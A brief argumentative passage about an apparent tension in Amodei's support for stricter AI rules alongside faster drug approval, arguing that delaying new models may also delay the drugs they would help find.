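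Amodei wants stricter rules for AI models but faster approval of the drugs they help discover, which now spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline. These positions are consistent if patients die when a drug is delayed but not when the next model is. But someone who expects the next model to find the drug will think that delaying the model also delays the drug.
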